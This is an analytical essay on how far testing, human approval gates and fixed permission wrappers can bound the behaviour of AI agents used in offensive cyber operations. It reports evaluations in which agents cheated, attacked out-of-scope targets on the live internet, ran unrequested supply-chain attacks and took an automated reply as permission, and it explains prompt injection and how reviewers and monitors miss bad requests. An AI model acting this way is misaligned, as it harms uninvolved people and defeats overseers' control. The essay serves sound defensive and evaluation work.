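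Ten attempts give a very rough estimate of a model's success rate. For 3 completions in 10 attempts, the usual 95 per cent interval is about 11 to 60 per cent, and for 6 in 10 it is about 31 to 83 per cent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable and their nine completions were divided between them by chance, a gap at least this wide would appear more than a third of the time. The newer version is probably better, because it also completed an industrial range that no earlier model had passed, but the counts on The Last Ones alone are not enough to show that.

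Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted route through it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Even 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate of 78 per cent, because an agent with that rate would still succeed in all 12 runs about 5 per cent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

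AISI had disabled the models' safeguards for these runs and given them no internet access. A configuration error also gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond to the intrusion. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation (*UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Infosecurity Magazine).

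These runs are cheap enough that the 1993 arithmetic looks less daunting. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million. Copies of a model can run in parallel, so the test need not take decades. A defence ministry could afford this, though it would also have to pay people to build the ranges and check the records.

But completing a range is not evidence of restraint. On The Last Ones, AISI imposed no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts, and an agent could earn a perfect score with methods that would ruin a real operation. These results support the case for use because they suggest that agents can do the work. The bound that the restated argument requires has to come from counts of the actions agents take outside their instructions.

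### Whether agents stay within scope

AISI also published such a count in July 2026, in a study of cheating in its cyber evaluations, meaning attempts to reach the goal by means that the task did not allow. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent, without being prompted to. Mythos Preview had the lowest of the five reported rates, at 7.8 per cent. With 475 runs the statistical uncertainty is fairly small (roughly 11 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4), but AISI calls its figures lower bounds because the monitor that searched the records may have missed cases.

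Later that month, agents in another AISI evaluation acted against people who had no part in it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two ranges. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block harmful hacking) and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

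The models left their scope in ten of 122 runs, a rate of 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4.5 to 14 per cent. The rate differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the out-of-scope actions and nine of the ten runs. It ran 43 times, so its rate was about 21 per cent, with an interval of roughly 11 to 35 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol left its scope in one of 35 runs. The other five models had no recorded cases in 44 runs between them, which by the rule of three is compatible with a shared rate of up to about 7 per cent.

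Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the runs as independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left on the internet. One failure therefore made others more likely. A military command that ran many agents against the same adversary could face the same problem, since each agent would work in an environment that the others had altered.

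AISI's own controls failed in several ways. Its network did not restrict where the agents could go, and it had no monitor watching the evaluation as it ran. General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but gave no explicit rules on how they could use the open internet.

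In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep their limits, although some agents did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. An offensive operation could easily create the same pressure, because a well-defended server may be unreachable by any route the command has authorised. The operator most needs to know how the agent would behave in that situation.

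AISI stresses that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and that it does not know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test. It also points out that companies do not offer models to the public in this configuration. That should reassure ordinary users more than it reassures a military command, because an agent for offensive operations would have to run without filters that block hacking and have access to live networks. In these respects, AISI's conditions resemble military use more closely than everyday use does.

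In September AISI published a follow-up, run entirely in simulation and again with the classifiers off. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack, outside the scope of its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks.

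GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI thinks the main limitation is that a model may behave differently once it notices signs of a simulation. It might be more careful because it suspects a test, or less careful because it thinks nobody can be hurt.

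OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. According to its system card, GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both sets of results may be accurate, because OpenAI used the kind of work its own engineers do, whereas AISI set a security task and looked for a type of attack that had already occurred in an earlier incident. A failure rate describes a model in a particular setting, so even a very large sample from one setting can mislead about another, including about which of two models is safer. OpenAI added a similar caution to the card a few days after publication, writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

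### Consistency from run to run

An average success rate also leaves out how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds in 80 per cent of its runs on every task. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on a given task is 0.8⁸, or 17 per cent. Another agent with the same average always succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest, so it succeeds eight times in a row on 80 per cent of tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. One of the best models of the time solved just under half of the tasks on average, but its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25 per cent.

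The all-or-nothing agent is easier to test, because one run per task reveals which tasks it fails and the operator can then keep it away from them. The agent with scattered failures may pass a rehearsal and then fail in the operation. But the all-or-nothing agent is more dangerous on a task that nobody rehearsed, because all its copies will fail together.

In a broader study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues proposed twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and applied them to more than a dozen models on two benchmarks. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The models they tested are older than GPT-6 Astra, whose unbroken successes on Zero Energy suggest that consistency on some difficult tasks has since improved a lot. But GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope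 targets in some of AISI's simulated runs and not in others, so it is much less consistent about staying in scope than about reaching its goal.

### New targets, adversaries and updates

Repeating a test on one network mainly shows how much an agent varies on that network. Suppose a tester builds ten ranges and runs an agent 3,000 times on each, and all 30,000 runs are clean. That is excellent evidence about those ten networks, but to predict behaviour on an eleventh, the tester has to treat the networks as the sample, so n is 10. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p of about 26 per cent, so a quarter of all similar networks could still contain something that leads the agent out of its scope. Reducing that figure to 1 per cent would take about 300 different ranges. AISI needed a specialist security company to help build its Zero Energy range, and had the National Cyber Security Centre help review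 the design. The difficulty of building enough different ranges is therefore likely to limit such testing long before the cost of the runs does.

The ten ranges would also have to be a fair sample of the networks the agent will meet, and in an offensive operation the adversary decides what those networks look like. The adversary can use prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows someone else's instructions. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of such attacks in automated internal tests, up from 96.23 per cent. If each attempt is independent and the model resists at those rates, an adversary now needs about 330 attempts for an even chance of success, instead of 18. This is a large improvement, but a state that expects intruders can plant several hundred pieces of text on its own machines. It can also study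 the model in advance and use only the attempts that work, in which case the average rate no longer describes its chances.

Earlier counts may not apply once the model is updated. In AISI's simulation, the rate of completed supply-chain attacks rose from zero to 6.3 and then 29.2 per cent across three successive OpenAI models. A tester who relied on GPT-5.5's clean record would have been badly wrong about GPT-6 Astra. Because a deployed model is static, as the California court found, a test result stays valid for as long as the operator keeps the same version, instructions and tools. But an operator who keeps one version for long forgoes much more capable successors. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 1 December AISI had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved the same range in little more than a third of the time.

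## Experiments on human approval

Testing can rarely rule out grave errors, so operators often require a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. This person is the control in the last section's arithmetic, which depends on how often they approve an action they should have refused. Researchers have measured this in several experiments, although few participants had training similar to a cyber operator's.

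### How a gate works

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham et al., 2026) describes a simple gate in CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM. The agent writes code for its next step. Before the code runs, a separate program scans it for tools the operator has marked as sensitive, such as one that changes a database. If the program finds one, it pauses the agent until a person approves the step. In a demonstration, a reworded request gets past an earlier filter and the agent writes code to delete a database, but the gate pauses the agent before the code runs.

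The operator has to choose which actions trigger the pause. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking some actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do. In the first section's invented operation, the agent might be allowed to read a file on a machine it has already entered, but would have to wait for approval before entering a new one.

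The reviewer then sees a description of the action, often only the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. To judge a request to enter a new machine, a cyber operator would need to know who owns the machine, how recent the evidence of ownership is, what the agent plans to do there and what the authorisation allows. The approval should cover only the exact action shown, or the agent could change the target afterwards.

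Finally, the gate needs a rule for when nobody answers. CUGA waits indefinitely unless its operator has switched on automatic approval. Waiting is risky in an offensive operation, because an agent sitting idle inside an adversary's network may lose its access or give defenders time to find it. But if silence counts as consent, the agent can act without review whenever the reviewer is busy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. The automated reply that GPT-6 Astra sometimes took for permission in AISI's simulation would not meet that standard.

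### Actions, plans and live supervision

A person can also approve a whole plan before the agent starts, or watch the agent work and stop it if something looks wrong. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes both from step-by-step confirmation, and they give the person different information.

Someone who approves an agent's plan sees the intended approach but not the details, which the agent fills in later. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that this person cannot catch a low-level mistake in a command, while someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. With live supervision, the agent continues unless somebody intervenes, so the supervisor has to notice the problem and react in time.

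In the invented operation, an officer might approve a plan to enter "through the hackers' staging machine" without learning that its address now belongs to a dentist. An officer who approves each action would at least see the address, but might not know that it had a new owner. An officer supervising live might realise the mistake when patients' appointments appeared on the screen, but the agent would already be inside the dentist's system.

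### Accepting a machine's wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Both errors have contributed to deaths in war. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated identification of aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and military practice at the time was to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By one account, they had rejected their own system's correct identification of it.

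Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on this in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. After five practice rounds, each person had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some of the distinguishing features hidden. After giving an answer, they received advice in most rounds and could change their answer. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect, and the instructions said it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

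The people who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. This rose to 25 per cent for people with a little knowledge and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most, so a little familiarity seems to make people more deferential before further familiarity makes them less so. But these figures include changes to the right answer as well as the wrong one. During practice, participants had identified only 2.65 out of 5 aircraft on average, barely better than guessing, so deferring to advice may have been sensible.

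A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), is more informative about trained reviewers. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who had done the same task, were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the answer against a guide, the civilians switched to the AI's wrong answer 9.0 per cent of the time and the cadets 3.9 per cent. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the study's statistical model estimates these rates at about 18 and 8 per cent.

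The gap remained when the researchers allowed for the cadets' greater skill at the task (they scored 77 per cent in practice, against the civilians' 52). Military training may not explain it, because the cadets had chosen their career and took the test three years later than the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, but its trial counts suggest that this figure includes people who had the right answer from the start and no reason to switch.

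Even the cadets' 8 per cent is probably optimistic for an approval gate. They had no cyber training, but in the easier rounds they had all the evidence they needed, and they committed to an answer before the advice arrived. A reviewer at a gate sees the agent's proposal first and often has little other evidence. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for agents, reviewers may make more of these errors as agents improve.

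### People overseeing agents

More recent studies test approval of an agent's actions directly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer saw 12 requests from an office agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file and later asks to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the action, people approved 55 per cent of the bad requests (66 of 120).

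*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or reject each action approved 40.3 per cent of the overreaching ones on average. This figure probably overstates their inattention, because one of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 per cent approved and which many people might want. Without that call, the rate is 32 per cent.

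The participants in both experiments had no relevant expertise, but in some ways they had better information than a cyber operator would. The tasks were everyday ones that anyone could understand, and the descriptions of the actions were accurate. In an adversary's network, the description an operator sees may be based on something the adversary planted.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that someone has tampered with an AI agent. The 303 participants worked with compromised agents on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, without knowing that the study was about security. Only 8.6 per cent noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7 per cent correctly identified the deception. Technical experts often did worse than others, apparently because they checked whether the agent's process looked right and paid less attention to its output. This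 raises the concern that expertise may not solve the problem. But the participants were trying to finish a task and, unlike a reviewer at an approval gate, had no explicit duty to approve or refuse.

People with relevant skills also struggle to catch mistakes that leave no visible sign. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed its checks, and sometimes faulty code that passed them. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the faults that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. They could read and test the code, so they were closer to a cyber operator's position than the volunteers in the other studies. Entering the wrong computer is likely to resemble a fault that passes the checks, because the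 agent would just report that it had gained access.

Live supervision has had mixed results. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 people on websites with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as boxes ticked in advance. Each person did half the tasks alone. For the other half, they supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent and could pause it or reject its actions. People did better supervising than working alone on ten of the designs, equally well on four and worse on two. Some of the improvement came from the agent itself, which the researchers had picked because it avoided more of these designs than competing agents did.

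The supervisors noticed fewer of the manipulative designs than people working alone did, because they looked mainly at what the agent was doing. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." They avoided many of these designs by ending a task whenever the agent did something unexpected. That habit is reasonable when shopping but may be a poor one in a network where an abrupt exit leaves traces. The supervisors also had no specialist skills and watched only one agent at a time.

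### Repeated requests

Suppose a reviewer catches 90 per cent of bad requests, which is much better than people managed in these studies. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 25 bad requests gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93

To bring this down to 5 per cent, the reviewer would have to catch about 99.8 per cent of bad requests. A reviewer who catches 45 per cent, as people did with a conventional prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, has a 91 per cent chance of missing at least one of three bad requests.

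The figure of 25 covers only bad requests. If 1 per cent of an agent's requests are bad, it takes about 2,500 requests to produce 25 bad ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents tend to look for another route when someone refuses them permission, so a single task may produce several bad requests. It also matters whether a reviewer's misses are independent, because a reviewer who always overlooks the same kind of mistake may miss as many bad requests on average as one whose misses are random, but miss them in clusters.

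The reviewer's catch rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because attention can decline as requests accumulate. Research on older kinds of permission request gives good reason to expect this decline, known as approval fatigue. Hossain and colleagues cite 2012 work by Felt and others, which found that few people understood the permissions an app requested at installation. They also cite a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people accepted consent boxes more or less automatically when the boxes resembled familiar ones. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had also become less careful with agents' requests over time, and sometimes skipped the review when a deadline was near.

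The agent experiments were too short to measure much of this. In Yan's study, participants who approved every action spent 142 seconds on their 18 decisions, about 8 seconds each. Sessions in the study by Hossain and colleagues lasted about 20 minutes. People were therefore still fresh when they approved a third to a half of the bad requests, and an operator at the end of a long shift might do worse.

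### The case for gates

One argument for gates is that they assign responsibility, because a recorded approval shows who permitted an action. This partly answers the earlier worry that nobody can hold a model to account. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites two older criticisms of this argument. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst, and Ben Green argued in 2022 that human oversight of government algorithms is a rubber stamp in practice. The experiments support both to some extent. If more than half of reviewers would approve a bad request because the prompt omits what they need to know, it seems unfair to blame the one on duty. Whoever designed the prompt should bear at least part of the responsibility.

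Approval gates work better for catching misunderstandings of intent. In Yan's study, people who reviewed every action blocked about 60 per cent of the unrequested ones and allowed 94 per cent of those the task needed, with no training and only a few seconds for each. People who set a task often know what they meant even when they left it out of the instructions. In Tang and colleagues' study, 70 per cent of people working alone noticed and corrected an extra item that a website had slipped into their basket, while agents sometimes noticed the item and left it there. In an offensive operation, this advantage depends on whether the reviewer helped plan the operation or at least read the authorisation closely.

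Supporters also say that an operator can reserve the gate for irreversible steps, so that requests stay rare and people take them seriously. That is sensible, but people are not necessarily more careful when an action is permanent. In the simulated day, 35 per cent of the participants asked to approve each action allowed the unrequested, permanent deletion of an old timesheet, the same share that allowed a 12-dollar insurance purchase. A gate at the last step also cannot prevent harm done earlier, such as entry into the dentist's computer. And as the invoice example shows, a reviewer may be unable to judge the last step without knowing what the agent did before it.

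### Better and fewer requests

Better information helps people reject bad requests. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of the request, each seen by 20 people. Adding the exact details of the action reduced approvals of bad requests from 55 to 43 per cent. Adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps reduced them to 33 per cent. Approvals were lowest, at 24 per cent, with a version that contained the same facts as the log but summed up the combined effect of the steps in one statement, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice records.

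The benefit of the summary itself is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two versions could be anything from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point decline. When violations depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with the summary and the same number with the log. A summary also depends on the monitoring program that supplies its facts, which missed about 11 per cent of violations in a separate test. A clearer display can also mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned record of an agent's steps made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

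People also refused more legitimate requests as they were given more information, from 8 per cent with the plainest prompt to 14 per cent with the summary. Half the requests in the experiment were bad, which makes this error rate look small. If only one request in 1,000 were bad, a reviewer who still refused 14 per cent of legitimate requests would wrongly refuse about 140 of them for each bad request. In practice, the reviewer would probably start approving more requests, both legitimate and bad.

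Reducing the number of requests did not improve protection in Yan's study. One group of 44 people saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged for review. These included all seven unrequested actions, and the group approved 46 per cent of those seven. Another 35 people wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions that reached them. Overall, this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who reviewed every action individually.

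They mostly avoided firm rules, choosing "ask" 81 per cent of the time. They may also have trusted the requests that reached them, assuming their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases, although the study cannot confirm this. The comparison is imperfect because some of this group were recruited later, without random assignment. Still, it suggests that reducing the number of requests helps only if reviewers examine each one more closely. A cap on requests would face the same problem, and somebody would have to decide in advance whether the agent may carry out the first action over the limit or must stop.

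Requiring two reviewers to approve each request looks more promising if they make mistakes independently. If each approves 24 per cent of bad requests, about 6 per cent get past both, while the share of legitimate requests approved falls from 86 to 74 per cent. Their mistakes will not be independent if both consult the same outdated record, so the second reviewer needs a separate source of information, which takes more time.

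Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. The warnings that worked best interrupted the task and made the facts easy to check. They also suggest training people by exposing them to deceptive agents in a safe setting. Over 90 per cent of the users they asked said afterwards that they had become more cautious, but these self-reports are weaker evidence than users actually detecting a later deception.

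### Speed and the choice of what to review

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 16 seconds with the plainest prompt and 33 seconds with the summary. At 33 seconds each, approving all 1,000 steps of a long task would take over nine hours, while approving only 20 would take 11 minutes.

The figures also allow a rough comparison of quick and careful review. If an agent makes 220 requests an hour, one reviewer can check all of them quickly and stop 45 per cent of the bad ones, or check about half of them carefully and stop 76 per cent of the bad ones in that half. If the reviewer picks the half at random, careful review stops only 37 per cent of all bad requests, fewer than quick review. Careful review stops more once the selected half contains at least 60 per cent of the bad requests. These numbers come from volunteers doing office tasks and would differ for cyber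 operators, but reviewing fewer requests carefully should still be better only if somebody can tell beforehand which requests are more likely to be bad.

An operator who cares more about damage than about the number of mistakes can instead select decisions for review by how much harm they could cause, and leave harmless errors alone. A supervisor with many agents has little alternative, because one person cannot review every decision. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) therefore treats oversight as a problem of allocating scarce attention, with explicit criteria for when an agent must stop and ask.

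The time available for approval also changes during an operation. Until defenders notice the intrusion, the command usually has time for someone to check who owns a machine and get a second opinion. Once they notice, even half a minute may be too long. The command therefore has to decide in advance what the agent may do without asking at that stage, such as disconnecting, and block everything else automatically.

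## Experiments on fixed rules and limited permissions

A deterministic wrapper can do this automatic blocking. It checks every request the same way, no matter how many came before, and takes milliseconds rather than the half a minute a reviewer needs. But someone has to write its rules before the operation starts, in terms a program can check.

### Reference monitors and confused deputies

Wrappers apply an idea that James Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. His reference monitor is a piece of code that every attempt to use a file or device has to pass through. Nobody should be able to bypass it or tamper with it, and it should be small enough for people to verify. The design does not depend on how the program making the request behaves, so that program may be faulty, hostile or non-deterministic.

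Three years later Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a set of design principles that includes least privilege. If a program has permission to read a file but not to delete it, no error in the program can delete the file.

In 1988 Norm Hardy described what can go wrong when a program has more authority than the person using it. A compiler, which translates code into a form computers can run, had permission to write in a protected folder that also held the billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) argues that agents are inherently confused deputies, because they hold a user's permissions while acting on text that other people may have written.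 An agent working in an adversary's network may be acting on text written almost entirely by that adversary.

This helps only if the monitor is separate from the model. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) that a monitor which correctly refuses 99 per cent of unauthorised requests leaves 1 per cent for an attacker to find and exploit. A language model that checks its own actions is at best a monitor of this kind.

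### The path of one tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a permission system that applies to individual tool calls. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list emailed by a colleague. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One of those emails contains a prompt injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger.

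Suppose the trick works and the model proposes a call to the email tool, with the stranger's address as the recipient. Before the call runs, Progent checks it against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, the values the model fills in, such as a recipient. At this point the rules allow the agent to read the 20 latest emails and to send Slack messages to one user. No rule allows it to send email, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an error message and then posts the summary, which a rule allows.

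Some systems also check where a call's arguments came from. An address the user typed is safer than the same address copied from a web page, even though the two calls look identical.

Nobody can write all the rules at the start, because the agent learns that it needs Slack only when it reads the to-do list. Progent therefore has a language model propose changes to the rules as the task proceeds. An ordinary program called an SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then examines each change. If P(c) means that the old rules allow a call c, and P′(c) means that the new rules allow it, the solver looks for any call that satisfies

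P′(c) ∧ ¬P(c)

that is, a call that the new rules allow and the old ones did not. If there is none, the change only removes permissions and takes effect automatically. If there is one, the change needs approval. The model can misjudge which permissions a task needs, but it cannot grant them.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of 97 office and banking tasks with 70 tools and 27 attacker goals. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent.

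Only 6 per cent of the rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, which should spare reviewers some fatigue. An agent exploring an unfamiliar network would probably need approval far more often, because each new machine would require a new permission. The operator can set Progent to refuse every expansion of the agent's permissions, send it to a person or accept it automatically, but automatic acceptance removes the protection.

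### Written instructions and hidden tools

Many operators rely only on telling the model what not to do. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please policy enforcement". Her example is a coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing. She recommends fixed code for any rule that someone can state precisely, but accepts that vaguer aims, such as not flattering users, may have to rely on a model. A program can enforce "keep out of hospitals" if the operator has a list of hospitals' addresses, but otherwise the agent has to recognise a hospital when it finds one.

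In *Prompts Don't Protect* (May 2026), the independent researcher Uppala measured how much worse written instructions are. Uppala built a registry of 507 tools in categories such as payments and analytics, and wrote 200 tasks that tempted an agent to use a tool from a category it had no permission for. In one task, a message claiming to come from the chief financial officer demands an urgent refund from an analytics agent. When three models were shown all the tools and given no instructions about permissions, they chose an unauthorised tool in 48.5 to 68.5 per cent of tasks.

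Uppala then listed the permitted tools in the prompt and forbade all others. The violation rate fell to 4.0 per cent for one small open model, 11.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0 per cent for another small open model. The last model had broken the rules least often without instructions, so that result was a poor guide to how it would behave with them. All three ran at temperature zero, so random sampling did not cause the violations.

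Finally, Uppala put a proxy, a program that relays messages, between the model and the tools. The proxy removed unauthorised tools from the list before the model saw it, then checked each call in case the model named a tool that was not on the list. Unauthorised calls fell to zero. Producing the filtered list took about 1.5 milliseconds, although that was on a single local machine.

The zero is more a consequence of the design than an experimental finding, as Uppala acknowledges. The experiment is better evidence about prompts, but it was a harsh test of them because the models had to pick a tool every time. In a separate test with ordinary requests, where the models could choose freely, the proxy never refused a permitted call. Compared with showing every tool, the proxy raised one model's success rate from 73.6 to 82.1 per cent, lowered another's from 59.3 to 48.6 per cent and made little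 difference to the third's.

Uppala's threat model, the list of attacks a defence is meant to withstand, leaves out several important ones. It assumes that nobody has stolen the key that certifies agents' identities or tampered with the tool registry. It also excludes cases where an agent hands its work to another agent with wider permissions. Because the proxy grants permissions by category, a payments agent allowed to issue refunds can still refund the wrong customer. An agent for cyber operations has the same problem with its most important tool, the ability to connect to other computers. It cannot work without this tool, but the danger depends on which computers it connects to.

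Iyer and Suresh Babu hide tools more selectively. Their method reveals a high-risk tool only when the task needs it and a trusted source has confirmed that the agent may use it. It also looks for a safer route to the goal by choosing the one with the fewest points. Each step adds 1 point plus λ times the step's risk, which is 0 for reading, 1 for a reversible change and 4 for an irreversible one. With λ at its default of 2, an irreversible step adds 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 points, so the method chooses up to eight reading steps over one irreversible step.

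In tests that included seven commercially hosted models, this method eliminated unauthorised exposure of high-risk tools, but it failed when outside text could forge the confirmation. In the first section's invented operation, the confirmation would be the statement "this computer belongs to the hackers". That statement would have to come from a record the adversary cannot edit, never from a file the agent found on the computer.

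Limiting each agent's permissions separately may also not be enough. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. For example, if one agent is allowed to add addresses to a list and another is allowed to access any address on it, the first can in effect decide which addresses the second can access. Parisel gives a mathematical method for finding such pairs but reports no experiments. AISI's July incident, in which later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, suggests that the concern is realistic.

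### CaMeL

Planted text can also change an agent's plan so that it misuses tools it is allowed to use. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, prevents this by keeping the model that makes the plan away from the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user wants an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a particular employee.

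1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores the notes as a variable, so the planning model never sees what they contain.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so planted text can corrupt the summary but cannot make this model send anything.
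4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin, and anything computed from that value inherits the label. Before every tool call, it checks the labels against a policy. The policy might, for example, stop private data from going to someone who has no right to read it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. Data from outside cannot add a step to the program, though it can affect which branch runs if the planning model wrote several. The guarantee holds for any text an adversary might plant, but it does not ensure that the summary is true.

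The guarantee makes the system somewhat less useful. CaMeL solved 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system, according to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. AgentDojo has flaws, however. In one example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the planted text replaced the details of a bill the agent was supposed to pay, so no agent could have completed the task. Scores for work done under attack can therefore make a defence look less useful than it is.

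A loss of 7 points on office tasks would be well worth accepting for a military command, but the loss in an offensive operation would probably be larger. CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before it has seen any data. This works for a routine job, such as checking every machine on a list for the same file, but an agent looking for a way through an unfamiliar network has to revise its plan after almost every result. Christodorescu and colleagues note that even ordinary agents often need to take new instructions from what they read, such as a tool's documentation, and that these are hard to separate from prompt injections.

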